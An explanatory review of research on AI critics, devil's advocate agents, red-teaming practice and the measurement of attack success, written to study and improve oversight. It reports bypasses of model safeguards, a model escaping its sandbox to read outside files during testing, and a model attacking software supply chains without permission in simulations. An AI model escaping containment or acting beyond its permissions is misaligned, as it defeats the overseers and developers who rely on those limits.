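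A confident critic is therefore not much more likely to reason well, at least in this setting. Whether a critic who reasons well is more likely to be right is a separate question that needs different evidence. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from logic puzzles, where agents that followed highly rated arguments usually reached the solution. But an essay or a business plan has no solution that a sound argument must lead to.

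### People advised by an AI devil's advocate

People can also receive assigned disagreement while they are still making a decision. Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave teams a language-model devil's advocate for risk-prediction tasks. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) summarises the study as finding that teams made better decisions under the right conditions, examining the information more carefully. Because researchers could verify the answers, this is the most direct evidence that such an agent can help people decide correctly.

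Group decisions often have no such answer, and some members have more power than others. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Korean participants into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards a bolder one, and juniors believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay.

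Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a GPT-4o agent posted a gentle counterargument to the majority every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
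|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and some said that the atmosphere became more open. The decisions hardly changed, and about 80% of them matched what the seniors preferred. A manager who asked the junior how the meeting had gone would therefore have heard about an improvement that the decision did not reflect. The groups didn't necessarily decide badly, since neither option was correct. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the agent, so the averages are uncertain.

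The relayed messages reverse the situation in Nemeth's experiments, where people knew that the dissent was assigned. Here the junior really disagreed, but the seniors believed the objection came from an AI performing its assigned role. One of them recalled, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors who had expected the agent to give their opinion more weight instead saw the group ignore it. An organisation that routes employees' concerns through an AI critic could weaken the authentic dissent it wants to protect.

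In their own study, Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students, working individually, to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 reflected on their work unaided, 15 followed written prompts about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received two rounds of objections from an AI agent. The agent presented each objection as coming from an imagined member of the public or city employee.

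| Average per student | Unaided reflection | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Changed the direction of the design (1 to 7) | 3.07 | 3.33 | 3.13 |

The agent's objections led to edits in the students' designs. One student had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically, but after the agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been devalued, the student changed the feature to add the residents' names to the existing report. But students in all three groups said the direction of their design had changed little. Much of the benefit also came from the written prompts, which involved no opponent.

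The students could also tell the agent which parts of the design to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 used this to protect ideas they had already settled on, such as a chatbot. This gave them control over the exercise, but a later reader who knew only that the design had gone through two rounds of criticism would not know which ideas had been excluded from the second.

### Confidence and accuracy

None of these experiments settles whether a visible record of challenge raises overseers' confidence more than their accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same work with and without such a record, and measure both. If C is the average probability that overseers give to their own verdict being right and A is the share of verdicts that are right, the quantity of interest is

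(C with the record − C without it) − (A with the record − A without it)

Suppose maintainers who see only the code are 70% sure of their verdicts and right 70% of the time. If a note that two agents challenged the change makes them 85% sure and right 72% of the time, the note would have improved their decisions slightly but made them overconfident by 13 points.

Carro and colleagues come closest to providing the necessary data. Their participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, and the researchers used these ratings to test whether confident judges are more reliable. Among participants who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. An overseer's confidence after a debate is therefore worth recording, although only 28% of participants were that confident. The scale ran from "not at all confident"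 to "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 doesn't mean that a participant expected to be right 85% of the time. Everyone in this sample had also read the arguments, unlike a manager who sees only a log entry.

Several of Han and Martelaro's students who had faced the agent said they felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested", which hints at how the problem could arise. Average confidence about future public design work was 5.60 out of 7 among students who faced the agent, 5.53 after unaided reflection and 5.00 after the written prompts, but these differences could be due to chance. Nobody independently rated whether the designs had improved. Han and Martelaro warn that students may treat an idea that survives the agent's objections as validated, although no resident or city employee has seen it.

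## When red-teaming becomes a formality

AI developers can also treat work as validated because it survived criticism. Before releasing a model, they assign a red team of people, other models or both to attack it, and then report that they did so. The value of that report depends on what question the developer set beforehand, how much access and time it gave the red team, what it decided would count as a finding, and who it required to act on one.

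Suppose the online shop is about to launch an assistant that can issue refunds. The shop can settle each point properly or only as a formality.

| To settle | A real test | The form only |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a customer get a refund for an order they never placed? | Is the assistant safe? |
| Access | The launch version, with its refund tool connected | An earlier version without the tool |
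| Time | Enough to adapt when the first attacks fail | One afternoon |
| A finding | Money leaves the test account | The reply contains the word "refund" |
| Who acts | A named manager can't launch until the team has retested the repair | The team files its report in a shared folder |

A red team can do everything in the middle column except the last row and still change nothing, much like a government's official dissenter.

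### Six early exercises

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was a remedy or "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. They examined public accounts of six exercises: one by Microsoft on Bing Chat, one by OpenAI on GPT-4, one by DeepMind on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early Claude models, and one at the hacker conference DEF CON.

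Each exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led a developer to withhold the model. The lack of withheld models is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it seems, because Feffer and colleagues could study only public exercises, and a company that abandoned a model would have had little reason to publicise its red-teaming. Many flaws also call for repair rather than cancellation. The more serious problem was that developers often gave no details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked.

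The exercises often had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would explore many risks. But crowdworkers and event participants had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take longer to elicit may have gone untested. Teams of experts had more freedom, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months.

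Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and in one of these they released all 38,961 attacks. Withholding examples can be justified because they may help real attackers, but Feffer and colleagues point out that a developer could still list the risks its team knowingly left untested, or say what the exercise cost. They also note that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because its employer wants to go ahead, while an external team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Their proposed checklist therefore includes a question before testing about how much risk is acceptable, and one afterwards about who is in charge of fixing the problems found.

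Practitioners share some of these doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming should critically examine whether a solution suits its problem, but that in AI it has narrowed to technical flaws in models. In the shop, a red team with this narrow focus would try to trick the assistant into paying refunds, but never ask whether an assistant should be able to pay them unsupervised.

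### Access and time

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen compiled the list using an AI model and spot checks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had seven days to test an early version of GPT-4.5 and spent three weeks testing GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days to test Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Many exercises have no published duration, so these cases may not be typical.

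Another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. That was more informative than a hurried report of no problems would have been, because nobody could mistake it for a pass.

Testers also need the right version of the system and enough information about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

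Governments can also interfere with access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK's AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The article notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch. The administration had reversed its request by October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

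### What developers did with the findings

Some red-teaming findings have led to quick changes. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online. Its trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI says early access helped CAISI understand the system before attacking the released product. Work by AISI and CAISI also led Anthropic to change the architecture of its safeguards. These cases are good evidence that not all red-teaming is a formality, although the accounts come largely from the companies that made the changes.

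In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's cybersecurity test set. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

A developer can also decide how much a finding matters. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The rating may be right, but it came from the company that wanted to release the model. Outsiders can at least dispute the rating, because Anthropic published it along with the incident.

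### How a thousand findings can shrink to three

An automated red team can attack a model thousands of times, and its software may sort the results without anyone reading them. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns every attack into structured findings and grades their severity automatically. Each finding links to the full conversation, so a person can check it. But someone who looks only at the total may think a system is more dangerous just because it was attacked more times.

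Harmless outputs that the software counts as successes can also inflate totals. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an exercise in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful request. The scoring program had matched a phrase and ignored the rest of the reply. According to the paper, scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attacks really succeed, a flagged reply has only about a 14% chance of being a real success, by Bayes' rule.

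In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated scorers to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. A human annotator counted successful attacks in 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's, while the scorers' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One scorer missed 35 of the annotator's 48 successes and reported 45 that the annotator had not counted, so the annotator agreed with fewer than a quarter of the successes it reported. That scorer rated one model as more vulnerable, another scorer rated the other model as more vulnerable, and the annotator found little difference between them.

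Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. If a model is asked for fake news and writes a story too absurd to believe, one scorer may count the attack as successful because the model complied, while another may count it as a failure because the story is harmless. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. The human labels came from one person, so they are useful for comparison but can't be treated as the correct answers.

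Developers can run into the same problem with their own tests. GPT-5.5 appeared to handle hateful content worse than its predecessor, scoring 0.868 against 0.943. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) traced the low score to translation requests, which the company's policies allow.

Totals also grow when an attacker finds one weakness and exploits it repeatedly. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model with a reward that depended only on success. To measure diversity, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its content and calculated the average distance, d, between attacks with the same goal. The share of diversity retained is

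Diversity retained = (sum of d over all goals after training) / (sum of d over all goals before training)

Across three runs, the attacker retained 61–63% of its diversity, while its first-attempt success rate rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. The share of near-duplicates rose from 0–4.5% to 13–21%. Longer attacks explain part of the decline in diversity, since the attacker retained 68–72% when Tava compared attacks of similar length. Tava used only 26 goals and chose when to stop after seeing interim results, so the size of the loss is uncertain. One would expect some loss of diversity, because an attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by looking for a second weakness once the first one works.

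Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal. In one of Tava's runs, the untrained attacker succeeded on 4% of goals at the first attempt but on 15% within eight. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates are between unlike quantities such as these, or rely on poor measurements.

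A high success rate does not guarantee broad coverage. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into a test system in 85% of runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 56%, but followed 98 different paths in 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite is therefore better for confirming a known weakness, and GPT-4o-mini for discovering new ones. *OpenRT* (2026) found a similar contrast between attack methods. One with a diversity score of 0.174 succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, while a much more varied method succeeded 11% of the time.

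*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) shows how few findings can survive a check.

| Set-up | Reported findings | Real attacks | Kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised agent | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Three simple agents, same starting point | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Three simple agents, different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |

The optimised agent reported the most findings and had the most real ones, but all five real findings were of one kind. The three agents with different strategies reported more than twice as many findings as those with the same starting point, but fewer were real. The numbers are too small to rank the set-ups, but they show that a count of reported findings is a poor guide to what a red team has discovered.

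The following count is invented. An automated red team attacks the shop's assistant and reports 1,000 successes, which a person then checks.

| Step | Left after the step |
|---|---|
| Count the reported successes | 1,000 reports |
| Remove 700 refusals that quote the request | 300 reports |
| Group reports that exploit the same weakness | 12 weaknesses |
| Remove 2 weaknesses that nobody can reproduce | 10 weaknesses |
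| Remove 7 with trivial consequences, such as a rude joke | 3 serious weaknesses |

Suppose the three serious weaknesses, which let customers claim refunds they aren't owed, account for only six of the 1,000 reports. If the shop repairs them, the total falls to 994. If it instead teaches the assistant to refuse without quoting the request, the total falls to 300, but the shop loses as much money as before. A manager who judges the repairs by the total would wrongly choose the second.

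The duplicates still have some use. If 200 differently worded attacks exploit one weakness, that weakness is probably easy to find. The shop can also try all 200 again after the repair to check that it blocks more than one wording.

Better measures start after someone has removed the false and repeated reports. *ASPIRE* (2026) calculates the diversity of confirmed, unique vulnerabilities with the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories:

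D = 1 − Σ (n_k/N)²

Here n_k is the number of findings in category k and N is the total. If nine of the shop's ten reproducible weaknesses involve refunds and one exposes customers' addresses, D is 0.18. With five of each, it would be 0.5. The index doesn't measure severity, so a developer needs other figures too. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports severity, how often vulnerabilities recur in independent trials, and a false-positive rate based on experts' checks of a sample.

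### When a red team finds nothing

A red team may report nothing because the system is sound or because the team missed its flaws. How strongly the report supports the first explanation depends on the team's hit rate, which is its chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 50% before the exercise, and the team raises no false alarms. Finding nothing then lowers that chance to about 9% if the hit rate is 90%, but only to about 47% if it is 10%. The two reports may look identical, so a reader also needs evidence about the hit rate.

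Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes several tests of safeguards similar to theirs against misuse for hacking. In one, a public competition, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts and found two bypasses that worked on single tasks, but no universal one. Anthropic estimates the effort at around 1,000 hours, which works out to roughly 36 seconds per attempt. Anthropic cautions that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and that they were attacking an older model with similar but not identical safeguards.

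AISI attacked Fable 5's own safeguards and within a few hours found a bypass that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. The competition counted only completed tasks, so the two results are consistent. But the 100,000 attempts gave little idea of how far a few specialists could get in three days.

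A better reason to trust a low success rate is that the same attacker has succeeded elsewhere. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually do, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than to the model's lack of skill. A developer can get similar evidence by planting a known flaw and checking whether the red team finds it.

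This comparison is little help in finding weaknesses that the attacker can't find in any model. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, developed a bypass that let it complete one of the harder tasks on Opus 4.8 protected by Fable's safeguards. It had started on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt the bypass to the launch version, so a three-day exercise would have ended before the bypass worked.

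Repeating old attacks rarely uncovers anything new, but it can show that a new version has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against bypasses found in earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cybersecurity bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once every new model passes a test easily, though, the test can't show which model is safer. OpenAI replaced one of its bypass tests with a harder one before releasing GPT-5.4.

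Reassuring results about what models can't do also go out of date. In June 2026, AISI reported that no model it had tested could complete "Doing Life", a simulated company network with basic defences. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

A good result also covers only the question the testers asked. OpenAI's refusal figures for Astra concern what users can persuade the model to do. In September, AISI examined what Astra does without permission and found that, in simulations, it attacked the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

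## How to measure whether criticism is substantive

The most direct way to test whether a critic's objections depend on the work is to plant flaws in it and see whether the critic finds them. Other tests take less preparation but are more prone to error. The table shows how six tests, strongest first, apply to the agent that reviews the online shop's code.

| Test | What the shop does | What it learns | How the result can mislead |
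|---|---|---|---|
| Plant flaws | Mixes changes containing known bugs with sound ones | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Require a witness | Accepts an objection only with checkable evidence, such as a test that produces two charges | Share of objections that hold up | Bugs the critic missed leave no trace |
| Check the source | Looks for code that contradicts the objection | Share of objections refuted | Somebody may have changed the code since the review |
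| Label the replies | Records what the coding agent did with each demand | Shares answered, conceded, partly met and dropped | The agent may concede a false point or drop a sound one |
| Remove the objection | Reruns the process without it | Whether it changed the outcome | The change may be for the worse |
| Measure the exchange | Tracks how the agents' positions move | Who responded to whom | Agents can move together towards a wrong answer |

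### Planting known flaws

Suppose the shop takes 100 thoroughly tested code changes and puts a bug into 50 of them. Two critics review all 100. A simple score for each critic is its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, h − f. A critic that ignores the work objects equally often to flawed and sound changes, so it scores about 0 however often it objects.

| | Objections to 50 flawed changes | Objections to 50 sound changes | h − f | Standard error |
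|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 40 | 10 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Critic B | 45 | 44 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.06 |

The standard error estimates how much the score would vary by chance if the shop repeated the test with other changes:

SE = √[h(1 − h)/50 + f(1 − f)/50]

Critic B caught five more bugs than critic A. But B's true score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.14, about two standard errors either way, so the shop can't tell it from a critic that ignores the work. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,000 changes of each kind. The score also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. To work out how likely a single objection is to be right, the shop still needs Bayes' rule and an estimate of how common bugs are.

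This scoring suits short items that a critic either passes or rejects. In a long document, a critic can nearly always find something to mention, so the test has to check whether it named the planted flaw. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included faulty equations, inconsistent numbers and misrepresented citations. They also kept an unaltered copy of each paper. Their own reviewing system, Skepthical, made about seven comments per unaltered astrophysics paper, so counting the papers that drew an objection would have revealed almost nothing.

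Skepthical identified 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 77% of those in machine learning papers. In astrophysics, it found 80% of the numerical errors but only 47% of the citation errors, a weakness hidden by the overall rate. The test also revealed differences between models that might all write respectable reviews. When each model was given the same one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

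To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues had other models and automatic checks examine the comments on the unaltered papers, since those papers might also contain real errors. They reported the share of comments that were clearly false. A developer also needs the number of false comments, because the share can rise even when the number falls. On the machine-learning papers, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false comments from 12 to 9 and its total comments from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

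Some tests count only the errors a critic catches. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them in 512 comments with high reasoning effort, and 66 in 704 comments with none. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 in 227 comments. Nobody checked the remaining comments, so systems may rank higher partly because they say more. Together, the 11 systems caught 93 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would want to know, such as the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures.

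### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A critic that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones. Mahmud had twelve models review the same 42 hardware designs with natural bugs and with planted ones. The natural bugs were mistakes language models had made when writing the designs, and the planted bugs were small alterations, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed natural bugs in 28 of 504 reviews and planted bugs in 9 of 504. They rejected correct designs about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%). The planted bugs therefore made the reviewers look better at catching flaws than they were. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right.

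A planted flaw can also be easy to spot because of how it was inserted. Human raters read 50 planted contradictions for *Beyond Imitation* (2026) and judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the models found them too easily.

Careful insertion can produce more realistic flaws. For *WitnessGym* (2026), two models compared 700 injected software bugs with 700 historical ones without knowing which were which, and the injected bugs resembled the real ones. But a set of flaws can be unrepresentative even when each one looks natural. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the faulty programs written by models for students' work. Yet the models mostly made tidy mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while 28% of the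 students' programs had logical errors that fitted none of the named categories. A critic that does well on the models' programs could therefore still do badly on the students'.

If a model writes the flaws, they may be the kind that other models easily notice. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, raise this concern about their own test, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors. They also checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 genuine, five ambiguous and two not to be errors. A critic would have lost marks for rightly ignoring those two. The shop could avoid some of these problems by testing its critic on bugs that its engineers have already found and fixed.

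### Requiring a witness

When nobody knows in advance where the flaws are, the developer can require evidence for each objection. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this evidence a witness. They define a critique of an answer a to a question q as a claim together with a witness w that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. The verifier V has a limited budget B of time or effort and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". The critique is valid if

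Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD

The verifier should need only a short excerpt of the answer to check the witness. A counterexample, a failing test or two contradictory statements would do, and so would the test in which the shop blocks the bank's reply and sees two charges. A critic can make three types of claim:

- incorrectness, meaning that the answer contains a specific error
- ill-posedness, meaning that the question is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete in a way that changes the answer
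- obscurity, meaning that missing or unexplained steps prevent the verifier from checking the answer within the budget

Claims of obscurity give critics a way to object to omissions, since the witness can be the place where a necessary step is missing.

The rules also exclude some token objections. The verifier rejects claims about trivial notation issues, and claims that blame the wrong step even if the answer is wrong for another reason. A critique that mixes one real error with some false claims still counts as upheld, so a critic could list many claims in the hope that one is right. Marro and colleagues allow the verifier to reject a critique that makes too many claims, though none of their critics made too many.

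In one experiment, eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. The critics alleged errors in just over 600 answers. Panels of other models unanimously upheld 566 of these claims and rejected 10, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the other 44. Critics that have to supply a witness can therefore produce objections that mostly hold up when checked.

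Marro and colleagues then used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to produce reference verdicts. These matched 88–96% of each critic's verdicts, although the same models' accuracy when answering the questions themselves ranged from 16% (GPT-3.5) to 99%. Even GPT-3.5's verdicts as a critic matched the reference 95% of the time. This supports the idea that finding an error is easier than avoiding one. But the reference verdicts came from a model, and a single agreement rate doesn't separate the errors a critic caught from the correct answers it wrongly flagged.

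Upheld witnesses also can't reveal the flaws that every critic missed. To estimate their number, the study compared pairs of answers to the same question, both of which had survived criticism. In 4.2% of 3,779 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This estimate is a minimum, because two answers that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

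Some sound objections can't be proved on the spot by a test or counterexample. For example, a reviewer may be right that a shop's refund policy will annoy loyal customers. A rule that accepts only objections proved this way would discard that warning.

### Checking objections against the source

If a critic gives no evidence for an objection, a second agent can search the criticised work for evidence against the objection. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with reviews that people wrote for NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Grok 4.5 divided the reviews into separate claims and checked them against 101 of the papers. To mark a claim as refuted, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program then checked whether the quotation appeared there and downgraded the verdict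 if it didn't.

The model judged 5,527 concrete claims, meaning claims that should be checkable against the paper itself. It refuted 18.2% and upheld 34.1%. The rest were partly answered, unclear or impossible to settle from the text. The model could uphold a claim only if the reviewer had said that something was missing and a search for at least three terms failed to find it. It couldn't uphold a correct complaint about a faulty step in a proof, so the 34.1% understates how often the reviewers were right.

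The 18.2% may be too high, because the reviewers had read the submitted papers but the model checked their claims against the final versions. If a reviewer complained that a comparison was missing and the authors then added it, the model would have found the comparison and marked a valid complaint as refuted. Of the refuted claims, 89% alleged that something was missing. The shop can avoid this problem by saving the exact code its critic read.

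The required quotation prevents the checking model from inventing a passage, but it doesn't guarantee that the passage answers the objection. In a test by Liu and colleagues, the model judged 48 of 50 constructed claims correctly. Every claim was that a paper had left something out, which is probably easier to check than whether a paper misinterprets its results.

### Labelling what happens to each demand

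A developer can also follow each objection to see whether anybody dealt with it. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, studied a system in which one agent proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental results and another criticises them. A separate model divided the criticisms into 332 demands and labelled the proposer's response to each:

| Label | Meaning | Share of demands |
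|---|---|---|
| Conceded | The proposer withdrew, corrected or weakened its claim | 61% |
| Answered | It gave a reason, evidence or grounds for refusing | 27% |
| Partly met | It dealt with some of the demand | 9% |
| Dropped | It never took up the demand | 3% |

These labels would reveal a system in which agents raise objections and nobody replies. But the labelling model was instructed not to consider which side was right, so a proposer that gave in to every false objection would have an excellent record. The "answered" label is also too easy to get. The confident reply in Qiu and Gill's example would probably have received it despite citing no code.

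A record that somebody resolved an objection can be even weaker evidence that the objection was substantive. Nguyen and colleagues ran a public website where people could have papers reviewed by an AI system, vote on its comments and mark them as resolved. Users marked as resolved 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked, so they seem to have used the feature partly to get rid of comments. A model classified 63 of the 283 disliked comments (22%) as correct points that the user had dismissed, although some were minor.

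People who summarise reviews can also leave out sound objections. At NeurIPS 2021, an area chair read each committee's reviews and wrote a note explaining the decision. Liu and colleagues found that 56.5% of the issues raised by three or more reviewers appeared in this note, compared with 5.7% of those raised by one. For issues raised by one reviewer, the rate was about 5% whether the check had upheld or refuted them. An overseer therefore can't infer that an objection was wrong from its absence in the summary.

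### Removing or replacing the objection

To find out whether an objection affected the result, a developer can rerun the same process without it. To allow for results that vary from run to run anyway, Byun and colleagues fixed the opening hypotheses and repeated the rest of the process five times each with no criticism, with up to one round and with up to five. A model then compared corresponding hypotheses from different runs and decided whether they described the same biological mechanism. The effect of changing the number of rounds is

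extra divergence = D(between) − D(within)

where D(between) is the share of hypotheses that differed between runs with different numbers of rounds, and D(within) is the average share that differed between runs with the same number.

In one of the four cases, runs without criticism never differed from one another, and runs with one round of criticism differed from one another in 58% of the hypotheses, so D(within) averaged 29%. A run without criticism and a run with one round differed in about 64% of the hypotheses, so the extra divergence was about 35 percentage points. Across all four cases, the first round added 34.5 points, while going from one round to five added only 1.3.

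Criticism changed what the system delivered, but nobody knew the correct explanations, so the changes may have made the hypotheses better or worse. Two runs that began with the same hypotheses and received one round of criticism usually ended with different mechanisms, so the runs can't all have been moving towards one right answer. Removing a round of criticism also removes a chance to revise, and revising might have changed the hypotheses whatever the critic wrote.

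A better comparison replaces the objection with another one. Qian did something similar by substituting neutral filler for a peer's argument, but filler doesn't challenge anything. Suppose the shop runs 100 flawed changes through its coding agent in three conditions, with these invented results:

| What the coding agent receives | Flawed changes it repairs |
|---|---|
| No objection | 20 |
| An objection copied from the review of another change | 50 |
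| The critic's own objection | 55 |

An irrelevant objection produces 30 of the 35 extra repairs seen with the critic, presumably because any challenge makes the coding agent look again, so the content of the critic's objections adds only five. The shop should also run code changes that were already correct through the same conditions, to see how many of them each kind of objection leads the agent to break.

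A result in which the coding agent repairs nothing is just as easy to misread. The objections may be worthless, or the agent may be ignoring good ones. If an objection comes with a witness, the maintainer can find out which by running the test, whatever the coding agent did.

### Measuring the exchange

Some debates concern questions with no agreed answer, which rules out planted flaws and most witnesses. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure how agents' positions move instead. At each round, every agent states a position x from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model rates its reasoning with a score q from 0 to 1. Engagement is the average, over agents and rounds, of

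q × |x(now) − x(previous round)|

Responsiveness counts a change only if it brings the agent closer to the others' average position in the previous round. To measure influence, the researchers credit an agent whenever another moves towards its earlier position, again weighted by q. If p is each agent's share of the total influence among A agents, then

asymmetry = 1 − H/log A, where H = −Σ p log p

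Asymmetry is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. A fourth measure, balance, is low when the agents suddenly converge or keep swinging between agreement and disagreement.

The researchers tested these measures by deliberately disrupting debates. Telling agents not to change their positions reduced engagement by 81%, telling them to ignore each other reduced responsiveness by 79%, and letting one agent dominate reduced equality of influence by 83%. The measures therefore detect what they should, although the drop in engagement was nearly guaranteed, since engagement measures how much positions change.

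Pitre and colleagues also compared the measures with accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro. The average of the four measures correlated with correct final answers at 0.52–0.57, compared with 0.17–0.20 for whether the agents reached consensus and 0.10–0.13 for debate length. When most agents were wrong at first, 74% of debates with high scores ended in the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores. Some of this association is built into the measures, because a wrong majority can't recover unless agents change their answers, and the measures give higher scores when they do. Accuracy stopped rising, or fell, when some of the scores became very high.

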